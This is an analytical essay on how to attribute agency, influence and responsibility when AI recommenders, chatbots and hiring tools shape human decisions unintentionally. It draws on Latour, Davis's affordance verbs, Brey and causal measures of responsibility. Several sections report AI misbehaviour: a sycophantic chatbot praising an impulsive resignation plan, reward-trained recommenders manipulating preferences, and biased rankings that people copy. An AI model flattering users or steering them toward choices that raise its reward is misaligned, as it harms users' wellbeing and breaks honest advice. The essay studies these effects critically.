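# Attributing agency and influence to AI systems that shape human decisions without intending to

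## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems select the videos and posts people see, suggest what people write, rank job applicants and give advice about work, health and relationships. Sometimes a system changes what a person does although nobody, including the company that built it, intended the change. Philosophers, computer scientists and legal scholars disagree about how to describe the system's part in the person's decision. The wording matters because verbs such as "decide", "persuade" and "manipulate" carry assumptions about who acted, and therefore about who should answer for the result.

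### Three cases

Three invented cases show the difficulty.

A student opens a video app at eleven in the evening to watch one clip. The app runs a recommender system, software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, and its developers have trained it to increase watch time. The system keeps showing her clips that suit her, and she goes to bed at three, though nobody at the company wanted her to lose sleep.

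A man tells a chatbot that he will quit his job in the morning, with no savings, to start a business he has barely thought through. The chatbot's developers trained it partly on users' approving ratings. The chatbot replies that the plan shows courage and drafts his resignation letter, which he sends.

A manager has 200 applications for one post. A hiring tool ranks them, and she reads the top ten and hires the applicant ranked first.

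All three have close counterparts in practice. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), YouTube changed its main targets around 2011–2012 from click-through rate (how often people click on a video when they see it) to watch time and session length. One explanation is that counting clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. Another is that longer sessions bring in more advertising revenue. Researchers still disagree about whether watch time is a good measure of what viewers value in retrospect.

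The chatbot resembles a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) listed "urging impulsive actions" among the update's effects and described those effects as unintended. Other models also agree with users excessively. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared 11 models with human respondents and found that the models affirmed users' actions 50% more than the humans did, even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

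The best evidence on the hiring tool comes from interviews with 22 recruiting professionals in the United States, reported in *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026). The recruiters generally believed that they kept final authority over hiring, but AI had often defined the job's qualifications, written the interview rubric and summarised the candidates before they made any judgement.

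### "The AI decided" and "it is only a tool"

People usually describe such cases in one of two ways, and both appeared in an American lawsuit over hiring software. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a rejected applicant alleged that the company's screening tools "make hiring decisions". According to the law firm Seyfarth, Workday answered that it simply provided a tool that applied the employers' criteria. The court's wording fell somewhere between the two. It said the complaint had plausibly alleged that the software was "participating in the decision-making process". The court ruled only on the allegations and made no finding about how the software works.

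Neither description fits the student. The recommender selected videos but not her bedtime, and she could have closed the app at any point, so "the AI decided" leaves out her part in what happened. "It is only a tool" is also misleading, because a tool in the ordinary sense serves the purpose of the person who uses it, and her purpose was to watch one clip. The recommender ordered the videos by a standard that the company had set and that she never saw, so if it is a tool, it is at least as much the company's as hers.

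The man already had his plan when the conversation began, and he sent the letter. But the chatbot endorsed the plan, whereas a word processor would only have helped him write the letter. A wavering person may well treat such an endorsement as a reason to go ahead.

With the hiring tool, the answer differs from one applicant to the next. The manager judged the ten people whose applications she read, though the ranking may have strongly influenced her judgement. For the other 190, the ranking nearly decided the outcome, although she chose to stop at ten. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how biased recommendations affect the people who receive them in *No Thoughts Just AI*. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 528 people picked candidates for 16 jobs from equally qualified men of different races. Without AI, or with neutral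 AI, they chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. With a biased AI, participants still made every choice themselves, but the recommendations changed the outcome. They followed the AI's preferences, selecting the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, according to a figure relayed in *BiasLab* (2026).

*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) offers a more careful version of the tool view. It objects to calling flattering chatbots "sycophantic", because a sycophant acts for advantage and a language model has no interests to advance. It prefers "complacent", meaning a tendency to go along with the user that requires no motive, and locates agency in developers and institutions. This is a reasonable warning against reading motives into software, but it does not show that the software contributes nothing of its own to the decision. A tendency to agree makes a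 difference to the man with the resignation letter whether or not it has a motive behind it.

### How training on a reward produces influence that nobody specified

The recommender and the chatbot both learn from a reward, a number that training pushes the system to increase. Developers let the system produce an output, score it, and adjust the system to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. They repeat this a very large number of times instead of writing a rule for each situation.

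For the video app, the score is minutes watched. Suppose that late at night, users like the student watch cooking clips for four minutes on average and cliffhangers for nine. Training then moves the cliffhangers up the ranking. Perhaps users watch them longer at that hour because tired people find it harder to stop, but the system needs no information about tiredness, and no engineer has to instruct it to keep anyone awake. The score does not include sleep, so lost sleep does not lower it.

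Recommender systems can also change what people prefer. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) gives the example of a shop whose recommender learns to shift customers' preferences in ways that raise sales and harm the customers, though its designers did not intend this. The people who run such a system may also find the change hard to detect. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that when a recommender keeps learning from its users, it becomes difficult to know whether the system has learned about the users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

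Effects that designers do not specify may still be foreseeable. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that anyone who chooses a recommender to deploy also implicitly chooses effects on its users, and that designers should estimate those effects beforehand.

OpenAI describes much the same loop for its chatbot. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. The April 2025 update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Timing probably matters too, because a user can give a thumbs-up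 to a response that calls his business plan brave long before he learns how the business turned out. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models that serve users' well-being, makes the related argument that encouraging risky actions tends to score well in short-term evaluations.

Ratings are one plausible source of the chatbot's endorsement among several, but it would be too simple to conclude that they teach flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human judgements between competing chatbot answers. In all three, the two answers were most often tied on agreeableness, but people chose the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for instance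 because the user was right. Some researchers have also reported sycophancy in models not yet trained on human feedback, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that this result did not replicate on OpenAI's base models.

The hiring tool's ranking can sway the manager even if nothing in the tool's training measured her reaction.

### Influence, intention and agency

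Influence, in the broad sense, is a difference that something makes to what a person believes, wants or does, whether or not anyone intended it. Both a heatwave and a friend's advice can influence people. The term covers a wide range of cases between determining a choice and having no effect on it, and the French sociologist Bruno Latour offered many verbs to describe them.

An intention is a commitment to bring something about, and it explains and guides what an agent does. The philosopher Donald Davidson at first analysed intention as a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, most philosophers of action now think this leaves out the role of intentions in planning and guiding action. For example, a man may want to leave his job and believe that sending a resignation letter would achieve this, without having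 decided to send one.

"Agency" has the least settled meaning of the three words. The earliest known English use of "agent", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, is in an alchemical treatise of 1471, where it meant "a force capable of acting on matter". Agents in that causal sense are everywhere, so calling an AI system one of them tells us very little. Philosophers usually use "agency" more narrowly to mean the capacity to act, which on the standard account is the capacity to do things intentionally and for reasons. That account goes back to Davidson and to the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In her book *Intention* (1957), as the New World Encyclopedia's *Action (philosophy)* summarises it, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, understood as a request for the person's reason for acting. Davidson added that the beliefs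 and desires that make an action reasonable in the agent's eyes must also cause it, and cause it in the right way.

The standard account allows for unintended actions, but only as by-products of intended ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you turn on a light and thereby alert a burglar. You did not mean to alert anyone, but alerting the burglar still counts as your action because you turned on the light intentionally.

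In this example, the phrase "without intending to" is ambiguous. The company's engineers deployed the recommender intentionally, so keeping the student awake may be something they did unintentionally. The same can be true of the recommender only if it did something else intentionally, such as ordering the videos to lengthen her session. If it has no intentions at all, her late night is an effect of the system, not an action it performed, even accidentally.

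Whether software can have intentions depends partly on what mental states are. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that attributing beliefs and desires to something is appropriate whenever doing so successfully predicts its behaviour. On this view, there is no obvious obstacle to intentional agency in machines. Realists about mental states require a system to have the right internal states, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is far from obvious that artificial systems have them.

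Lawyers use "agent" in another sense, to mean someone who acts on another's behalf. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court in the Workday case allowed an "agent" theory to go forward. The possible agent was the company, to which employers had plausibly delegated the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. The ruling has no bearing on whether the software acts for reasons.

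### Four senses of responsibility

Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it helped bring it about, which doesn't imply fault. A storm can be causally responsible for a car crash. Someone is morally responsible for an outcome if it is fitting to blame or praise them for it, and most accounts require that they have some understanding of what they are doing and some control over it.

Accountability means having to explain an outcome, correct it or bear its consequences. OpenAI accepted accountability when it wrote that interpreting user feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility", explained its decision to launch despite some testers' unease, and restored the earlier model. Legal liability is a separate matter because each body of law sets its own conditions for it.

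People can be responsible for effects that they did not intend, as Hornsby (1998) notes in *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law*. She points to the legal ideas of recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk), negligence (failing to take reasonable care) and strict liability (liability without fault). Some philosophers still worry about responsibility gaps, which are harms for which it seems someone ought to be responsible, although nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

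A trial in Los Angeles shows that liability can require more than causation. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges ...* reports that in March 2026 a jury found both companies negligent in designing and operating products that had harmed a young user, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Her lawyers did not have to prove that social media was the sole cause of her difficulties. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, they only had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor". Without negligence, the companies would not have been liable even if their products had been a substantial factor. The case does not fully match the student's, because the jury also found "malice, oppression or fraud". Both companies said they would appeal, and in June a judge refused to overturn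 the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports.

### Four questions to keep apart

Arguments about cases like these often treat an answer to one question as if it answered another. At least four need separate treatment:

1. What kind of influence did the system have? It might have brought an option into view, made one easier to take, offered a reason or played on a weakness.
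2. How much difference did it make? This depends on what the person would have done otherwise.
3. How much of an agent is the system? Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, suggest treating agency as a set of capacities that systems have to different degrees. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of them.
4. How does the influence relate to the system's aims, if it has any? The influence might be an accident, something that training selected for, or something the system intended.

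The answers can vary independently. A confusing ballot paper may change thousands of votes without being an agent, while a skilled salesman may intend to persuade a customer and fail. If the man with the resignation letter had made up his mind before he opened the chatbot, its endorsement made little difference to his decision. Training might still have selected for such endorsements, and the company would still have reason to find out, because the next user might be undecided.

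## Kinds of influence between determining a choice and having no effect

Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, held that material things can affect the speed and direction of social change but only people can set it in motion. Latour (2005) quotes him in *Reassembling the Social* as an example of a view that Latour wants to replace and thinks most sociologists still hold. Latour's alternative provides terms for influence that falls short of control, and other writers on technology have tried to organize such terms more systematically.

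### Latour's test for an actor

For Latour, an actor is "any thing that does modify a state of affairs by making a difference". He objects to counting only humans who behave intentionally and meaningfully as actors, because a hammer, a basket or a list then could not act, and a researcher would have no reason to ask what any of them contributed. He also uses the word "actant", which is less suggestive of a person.

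Latour counts something as an actor if it makes a difference to the course of another agent's action and some trial would allow someone to detect that difference. He asks his readers to compare hitting a nail with and without a hammer, slowing a car with and without a speed bump, and running a company with and without bookkeeping. Anyone who finds the two versions different has accepted that the object did something.

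An earlier essay, *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (Latour, 1992), finds out what an object does by imagining what people or other objects would have to do without it. For example, without hinged doors, visitors to a building would have to knock a hole in the wall and then brick it up behind them. The same exercise works for the hiring tool. Without it, the manager would have to read all 200 applications, hand them to an assistant or find some other way of discarding most of them, so the tool does the work of a first reader. The exercise doesn't show which applicant she would have hired without the tool.

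An object can pass the test without causing the whole action. Latour denies that baskets "cause" the fetching of provisions or that hammers "impose" the hitting of nails. He writes that there might be "many metaphysical shades between full causality and sheer inexistence", and that things might authorise, allow, afford, encourage, permit, suggest, influence, block, render possible or forbid.

One of Latour's examples resembles the case of the student with the video app. A television's remote control helps keep a viewer on the couch, though no one would claim that its infrared signal compels him to watch. Latour suggests throwing the remote away and seeing how long you keep walking to the set to change channels. An app that starts the next clip automatically requires even less effort than a remote, since the viewer doesn't have to press a button.

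Latour also explains why people overlook this kind of influence. They notice objects when engineers are designing them, when newcomers are struggling to use them, and when they break down. Once the objects work smoothly, people stop noticing them, although their effects continue. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a breakdown in this sense. After the update went wrong, OpenAI explained in detail how its reward signals had affected the chatbot's answers.

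### Affordances

In a footnote to his list of verbs, Latour credits the notion of affordance to James Gibson, a psychologist who studied visual perception and coined the noun. *The Theory of Affordances* defines the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A surface that is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough and rigid enough affords support. A physicist could measure those four properties, but whether the surface will hold an animal up also depends on the animal. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a cow. A ledge at an adult's knee height affords sitting for the adult but is too high for a small child.

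Gibson concluded that an affordance depends on the environment and the animal together, so it is either both objective and subjective or neither. If he is right, no one can tell how an app's feature influences people by inspecting only the app.

The sociologist Jenny Davis turned this idea into a more definite scheme. A student had asked her how a wooden fence around a property differs from a rope, since both keep people out. In a post for The Society Pages in February 2015, Davis answered that the two afford the same thing with different degrees of force. She proposed four verbs for the degrees, which were request, demand, allow and encourage. A commenter asked for whom a request is only a request and for whom it is a demand. In *Theorizing Affordances* (2016), Davis and Chouinard added two verbs, discourage and refuse, and a set of conditions that address the commenter's question.

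The verbs fall into two groups. "Request" and "demand" describe bids that an artefact places on its user. The user can plausibly get around a request. Facebook prompted new users for a profile picture, for example, but the site worked without one. A demand sets a condition for using the artefact, as when Facebook did not complete a registration until the user had chosen a gender. "Encourage", "discourage" and "refuse" describe how the artefact responds to something the user already wants to do, by making the action easier than the alternatives, putting obstacles in the way, or making it unavailable. "Allow" belongs to both groups and covers cases in which the design does not steer the user either way. All six verbs are metaphors. A web form has no wishes, and it "demands" a date of birth only in the sense that the next page does not load without one.

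Davis and Chouinard name three conditions that change which verb applies:

- Perception is what the user knows about the artefact. Gmail's option to unsend a message used to lie several clicks deep in a settings menu, and neither Davis nor Chouinard knew that it existed. In their terms, Gmail allowed some users to retract messages and refused the two of them.
- Dexterity is what the user is able to do with it, physically and mentally. A staircase encourages one person to go up to the next floor and refuses another who uses a wheelchair.
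- Cultural and institutional legitimacy is the support that norms and rules give to the use. A car invites a licensed driver to take the wheel, while an equally skilled person without a licence has to sit in the passenger seat.

Davis's later paper, *'Affordances' for Machine Learning*, applies the framework to systems that learn from data. It describes affordances as the ways a technology's features shape its effects without determining them.

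The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who also builds on Latour, says more simply that technologies invite some actions and inhibit others. In his account, which he calls mediation theory, technologies also shape what people perceive. The hiring tool's ranking, for example, makes some applicants look strong and others look marginal before the manager chooses anyone. Davis's verbs start from an action the user might take, so they can miss this influence on how she sees her options.

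### The three cases, feature by feature

A single verb rarely fits a whole system, so it is easier to apply the verbs to individual features. Suppose that the video app starts the next clip automatically, and that the hiring tool opens on a page with the first ten applicants and a button for the rest. The table classifies five features of the three invented cases in Davis's terms and lists a different hypothetical user for each.

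| Feature | For the person in the case | For a different user |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay: the next clip starts unless the viewer stops it | A request to the student, who came for one clip | Encouragement, for a viewer who planned an evening of videos |
| Ordering: the tool lists applicants by score | Encouragement to the manager to favour those at the top | Close to a demand, for a recruiter whose employer insists on the top-ranked applicant |
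| Default: the first page shows ten names | Discouragement from reading further | Refusal, for a manager who never notices the button |
| Phrasing: the chatbot calls the plan courageous | Encouragement to the man, who already wants to resign | A request, for someone who mentioned resigning only in passing |
| Omission: the chatbot never asks about savings | The man may go ahead without a plan for the rent, so "allow" fits best | No practical difference, for someone with two years' income in the bank |

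The second row shows most clearly how one feature can encourage one user and demand something of another. The manager can pass over the top applicant whenever she likes. A junior recruiter at another firm sees the same list in the same software, but his employer disciplines staff who depart from it. The difference lies in what Davis calls institutional legitimacy. A feature's effect can also depend on what the user knows. Davis and Chouinard mention apps that request a user's location and in effect demand it from people who cannot work the privacy settings. Knowledge can also weaken an effect, as when a sign warning of an electric fence no longer deters anyone who has seen cows lean on the wire unharmed.

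Some of these classifications are debatable. Autoplay might count as encouraging the student if she partly wanted to keep watching when she opened the app. The choice between "request" and "encourage" depends on what the user wanted beforehand, which people often do not know themselves and a log of their clicks would not settle.

Omission is the hardest feature to classify, because when the chatbot doesn't mention money, it neither asks anything of the man nor puts an obstacle in his way. By Latour's test, the omission may still have made a difference. If a question about the rent would have led the man to wait a month, then leaving it out helped to bring about his resignation. But every reply leaves out an unlimited number of things, including some that would have changed the man's mind for bad reasons. Singling out this omission as an influence therefore requires a standard for what a reply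 should contain, such as what a sensible friend would have asked, and neither Latour's test nor Davis's verbs provide one.

Omission can also be the most forceful feature. If the hiring tool discards some applications before it displays the list, the manager cannot choose those applicants and may not know that they applied. This amounts to a refusal, though the screen doesn't show it. The recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed were in a similar position when AI had defined the job's qualifications before they began to judge anyone.

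Davis's verbs also leave out the 190 applicants whom the manager never reads about, because the verbs describe relations between an artefact and its user, and these applicants don't use the hiring tool. Brey (2005) notes in *Artifacts as Social Agents* that artefacts constrain bystanders too, as when noisy machinery makes conversation impossible in the street. The hiring tool affects the rejected applicants through the manager's decision to stop at ten. A full description of the case therefore needs at least two relations: the ranking encourages the manager, and the manager, relying on it, turns the applicants away.

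### Whether the verbs form a scale

Latour lists ten verbs without ranking them. "Block" and "forbid" sound stronger than "suggest", but "authorise" concerns permission rather than strength, and "influence" is general enough to cover all the others. His argument does not require a ranking, only that there are possibilities other than full control and no effect.

Davis's verbs have more structure, since a demand is stronger than a request and a refusal is stronger than discouragement. Davis and Chouinard call the six verbs reference points along a continuum, but they add that the verbs are neither rigid nor exhaustive and that a feature can shift from one to another. In the interview *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford* (Laddapong, 2021), Davis called them "categorical hooks". That description seems more accurate than a continuum, because the verbs vary not only in strength but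 also in whether the feature pushes towards an action or away from it, and in whether the user or the artefact starts the exchange. "Demand" and "refuse" can also describe the same feature, such as a form that demands an email address and so refuses anyone who withholds one.

Kinds of influence can be ranked on a single scale when the action and the user stay the same. Latour's 1992 essay describes a series of devices for making a driver wear a seat belt. The first is a flashing red light, followed by an alarm, which Latour says he once endured for twenty seconds before giving in. A sensor in the belt could prevent the engine from starting, and a later design straps the driver in automatically when the door closes. With each device, it becomes harder for the driver to go without the belt. The order is not absolute, though, because Latour had a garage disconnect the sensor.

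Autoplay and the chatbot's praise can't be ordered this way, because they act on different people and different decisions. A strong verb also doesn't imply a large effect, so the size of an influence needs its own measure. The biased recommendations in the University of Washington's hiring experiment were requests at most, yet they strongly affected whom participants chose. A demand can change very little, as when a form requires information that everyone would have given anyway.

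### The quarrel over scallops and door closers

Latour and his colleague Michel Callon had been writing about objects and animals as actors since the 1980s, and other sociologists of science objected. In *Epistemological chicken*, Collins and Yearley (1992) criticised two papers in particular, one by Callon on scallops in a French bay and one by Latour on door closers. In their reply, *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, Latour and Callon (1992) said the critics had accused them of bringing back naturalism and technical determinism. Naturalism here means using nature itself to explain what people come to believe about it, and technical determinism means using machines to explain how society develops.

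A door closer illustrates the charge of naturalism. To say what its spring contributes, a sociologist has to rely on a technical description of springs, usually an engineer's. But sociologists of science had set out to explain how such descriptions win acceptance, which they could hardly do while taking them for granted. Researchers on AI face a practical version of this problem, because much of what outsiders know about the effect of the thumbs-up signal on ChatGPT comes from OpenAI, the company whose conduct is in question.

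Latour and Callon replied that the critics' approach had led to a dead end. In Brey's summary of the argument, an account in which only humans act leaves objects powerless, although they plainly play a part in events, while an account in which technology drives change by itself is deterministic. Latour and Callon wrote that the way to stop alternating between these "two absurdities" was to redistribute the roles.

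Davis agreed in her 2015 post with critics who called actor-network theory (the approach Latour and Callon founded) deterministic. That charge does not fit Latour's 2005 book well. The ranking can have made a difference to the manager's choice even if she made the choice herself and other things mattered more. Latour concedes in a footnote that his claim about objects would amount to technical determinism if detached from the rest of his theory, which treats every action as the joint work of many participants. People often detach it this way when they describe AI, for example in a headline about an algorithm that kept a teenager awake.

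### Brey's comparison of three views

Philip Brey, a philosopher of technology, divides the positions in this debate into three and criticizes each. Realists hold that an artefact's design gives it powers of its own. Social constructivists hold that an artefact has only the powers that people attribute to it. The hybrid view, which Brey identifies with Latour and Callon, does not separate the artefact's contribution from people's and describes both in the same terms.

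Brey argues against realism with the example of pink baby clothes, which reinforce a stereotype about girls only in societies where people associate pink with femininity. The dye alone does not have that effect. He argues against social constructivism by pointing out that a ten-foot bus will not fit under a nine-foot bridge, whatever the driver believes.

Brey is more sympathetic to the hybrid view. He grants that a common vocabulary lets a researcher see that a hotel porter and a mechanical door closer do the same job, but he objects that it also hides important differences, especially between physical and symbolic force. People resist physical force by disabling or modifying the artefact, and symbolic force by producing other symbols.

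Latour compares a driver who slows down near a school because of a sign with one who slows down to protect his suspension from a speed bump. He calls the difference both big and small, and he objects to labelling the first case social and the second merely material. He wants sociologists to study the bump as well as the sign. This is a good reason to study both, but not a reason to describe them in the same words.

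Brey's objection also applies to Davis's verbs. "Encourage" means making an action more inviting, but it doesn't specify how. It covers both autoplay, for a viewer who wants to go on watching, and the chatbot's praise. Autoplay removes a small effort, and anyone who finds the setting can switch it off. The praise gives the man what looks like a reason, so he would need a different remedy, such as a second opinion from someone who has run a business.

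Brey proposes a fourth view, "differentiated constructivism", which separates the contributions of design and interpretation where possible. In the hiring example, the tool's design puts one applicant at the top of the screen, and the manager interprets that position as a sign of merit. Separating the two helps the company choose a remedy. If she follows the list because she tires after ten applications, the company could show the applicants in random order. If she follows it because she believes the score measures ability, a random order with the scores still attached would change little, and the company would have to explain what the score measures.

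The two cannot always be separated. Brey admits that perceiving physical features involves some interpretation, and a chatbot's reply affects a reader almost entirely through its meaning. But for rankings, defaults and autoplay, a designer can usually vary the layout and the explanation separately and see which change alters people's choices.

### Whether making a difference amounts to agency

A kettle and a language model are both actors by Latour's definition, since boiling water with a kettle differs from boiling it without one. This seems absurd only if "actor" is meant to describe what kind of thing something is. In a 2014 paper that David Banks reviewed for The Society Pages, the sociologist Edwin Sayes defends actor-network theory as a method for identifying what took part in an event. On his reading, the theory uses a "minimal conception of agency" that includes everything that makes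 a difference to something else. The fact that kettles and language models both meet this standard therefore tells us little about how alike they are.

The test does leave out an important difference between the chatbot and a kettle. The chatbot's reply depends on how the man describes his plan and may change if he voices a doubt, whereas a kettle heats all water the same way. This responsiveness bears on how much of an agent the chatbot is, and answering that question requires finer distinctions than the term "actant" provides.

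The case for calling all of this agency is that, as Latour argues, sociologists failed to study what objects did as long as they kept the word for people. The case against is that philosophers already use the word more narrowly, for acting on reasons. The driver can explain that he slowed down to spare his suspension. The speed bump also affected his driving, but it did not act for a reason.

Latour does not deny this contrast. In another footnote he cites evidence that two-month-old babies can tell intentional movements from unintentional ones, and he replies that "a difference is not a divide". Sayes says that actor-network theory decouples agency from intention, subjectivity and free will. Agency without these is influence in the broad sense, and "influence" is the clearer term. Latour's test still works with this term, because it depends only on whether a difference occurred. A researcher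 can then report that the ranking influenced the manager without suggesting that the ranking had a reason to do so.

The choice of word also affects what people say about responsibility. Brey objects that people using the hybrid vocabulary cannot single out humans as morally responsible or as victims without applying the same terms to things. Sayes, who is more sympathetic to Latour, largely agrees. Replying to Banks's review, he pointed to his own remark that actor-network theory makes it impossible to ask which individuals and groups should be held accountable. Davis, in The Society Pages, quotes Latour as writing of shootings that "responsibility for action must be shared among the various actants". If he means causal responsibility, this is true, since the gun helped cause the death. Moral responsibility would require a further argument, because a gun neither understands nor controls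 what is happening.

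## How much difference a system makes to a decision

Latour's test shows whether an object made a difference to what someone did, but not how large the difference was. Measuring its size means comparing what people did with what the same people would have done without the system, or with another version of it. Philosophers and statisticians call this a counterfactual contrast. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) defines influence in similar causal terms, as one agent's action causing a change in another agent. The counterfactual comparison works equally well when the influence comes from something nobody would call an agent, such as a list or a default setting.

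### The average effect and the individual choice

Suppose 1,000 employees have to choose between two health plans, A and B. Without an AI system, 400 (40%) would choose B. When an AI system lists the plans with B at the top, 520 (52%) choose it.

Y(1) is an employee's choice when the AI lists B first, and Y(0) is the same employee's choice unaided, where B counts as 1 and A as 0. The effect on one employee is Y(1) − Y(0). It is 1 if the ordering moved her to B, −1 if it moved her away from B, and 0 if she would have made the same choice either way. The average treatment effect is the mean of these effects over all 1,000 employees, which here is 0.52 − 0.40 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

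Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same employee, because she chooses either with the list or without it. Researchers therefore assign people at random to the two conditions and compare the groups. If each group has 1,000 members, chance will hardly ever produce a gap of 12 points, so the researchers can be nearly certain that the ordering influenced the group.

If the ordering pushed nobody away from B, 400 of the 520 people who chose B would have chosen it anyway, and the ordering made the difference for the other 120, about 23% of the 520. The data don't show which people were among the 120. Asking them may not help either, because all 520 may sincerely give the same reason for their choice, such as a lower premium.

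The 23% is a minimum, because a prominent position can also put people off, for instance if they suspect that the top plan earns someone a commission. If it put off 50 employees who would otherwise have chosen B, it must have led 170 others to choose B for the total to reach 520, and the share rises to about 33%. An average effect of zero can likewise result from a great deal of influence in opposite directions. Many employees may also have been undecided, with the ordering slightly raising each one's chance of choosing B. The experiment would then produce the same two percentages, but there might be no fact about which 120 people the ordering moved.

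The size of an effect also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose only 30% choose B when the AI lists A first. Listing B first then raises B's share by 12 percentage points compared with unaided choice and by 22 compared with listing A first, and both figures are correct. Similarly, the claim that the video app made the student lose four hours of sleep is incomplete without a stated comparison, such as the same app without autoplay, the app with a different ranking, or no app at all.

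Some experiments come closer to measuring a system's effect on an individual by asking each person to decide both before and after seeing the system's answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. They changed it on 32.7% of the trials in which the AI disagreed with them and on 0.3% of those in which it agreed. Since they so rarely changed their answer when the AI agreed, its disagreement probably caused nearly all of the changes. This design suits quick, repeated judgements better than a decision like the man's resignation, which he makes once. Committing to an answer first may also make people more reluctant to change it.

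### Responsibility for a single outcome

An average effect describes a group, but Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* offers a measure of responsibility for single events whose causes are already known. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, changing any one vote would make no difference, so a simple counterfactual test implies that no voter caused the victory. The measure instead uses k, the smallest number of other things that would have to change before a given vote became decisive. The degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 0 for anything that was not a cause.

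In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one voter's switch could change the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1.

Responsibility here means causal responsibility. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their measure, so it applies to a software score as readily as to a voter. For example, a hiring panel might decide by majority, with one vote from an AI score and two from human managers. The panel hires the candidate in each of the following cases.

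| How the panel voted | AI score | First manager | Second manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0, each vote independent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2–1, second manager against | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3–0, first manager copies the AI score | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When three independent votes are all in favour, one other vote has to change before any given vote becomes decisive, so k is 1. When the vote is 2–1, either member of the majority could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 for each of them. The degrees add up to 1.5 in the first case and 2 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

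The last row matters most for AI. The minutes of the meeting would record the same unanimous vote as in the first row, but if the first manager copied the score, a different score would have changed two votes and reversed the decision. People who rely on a system can make it decisive without giving it any more formal power. The University of Washington's hiring experiment suggests that such copying could realistically happen.

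Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, for someone who is uncertain about the facts. It is the degree of responsibility the person should expect an action to have, given what they believe before acting. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, though none knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

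The same calculation applies to the health plans if the ordering pushes nobody away from B. Before an employee has chosen, the ordering's expected degree of responsibility for a choice of B is 0.12, because it makes the difference for 120 of 1,000 employees. Once she has chosen B, the figure rises to 0.23. This expectation is based on the beliefs that someone, such as the designer who decided on the ordering, has about employees. A list has no beliefs, so it can have a degree of responsibility but no degree of blame.

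Some evidence suggests that the measure matches ordinary judgement. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a study in which Gerstenberg and Lagnado had people play a game in groups and assign responsibility for the result. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted those assignments better than a simple counterfactual model did. The measure's main weakness is that k counts the changes needed without regard to how likely they were. An outstanding candidate might win 3–0 from almost any panel, and each vote would still have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that accounts for what is normal or typical.

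### Robustness and resistance

Two influences of 12 points can differ in how robust they are to changes in circumstances. One ordering effect might appear only when employees are in a hurry, while another might persist even when they have a week to decide, know that the list is biased or have money at stake. Knowing which kind of effect is present helps an employer who wants to reduce it, because giving employees more time would work only on the first.

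Influences also differ in how hard they are to resist, which depends on how much effort, attention or money a person needs to act otherwise. As with Davis's verbs, an influence that is weak in this sense can still have a large effect. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues treat being hard to resist as a separate ethical objection to an influence, and they name flattery and seduction as techniques that can make an influence hard to resist.

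People usually also need to notice an influence before they can resist it. Someone who does not realise that a ranking favours one plan has no reason to correct for it, even if doing so would take one click.

### Writing assistants with a built-in opinion

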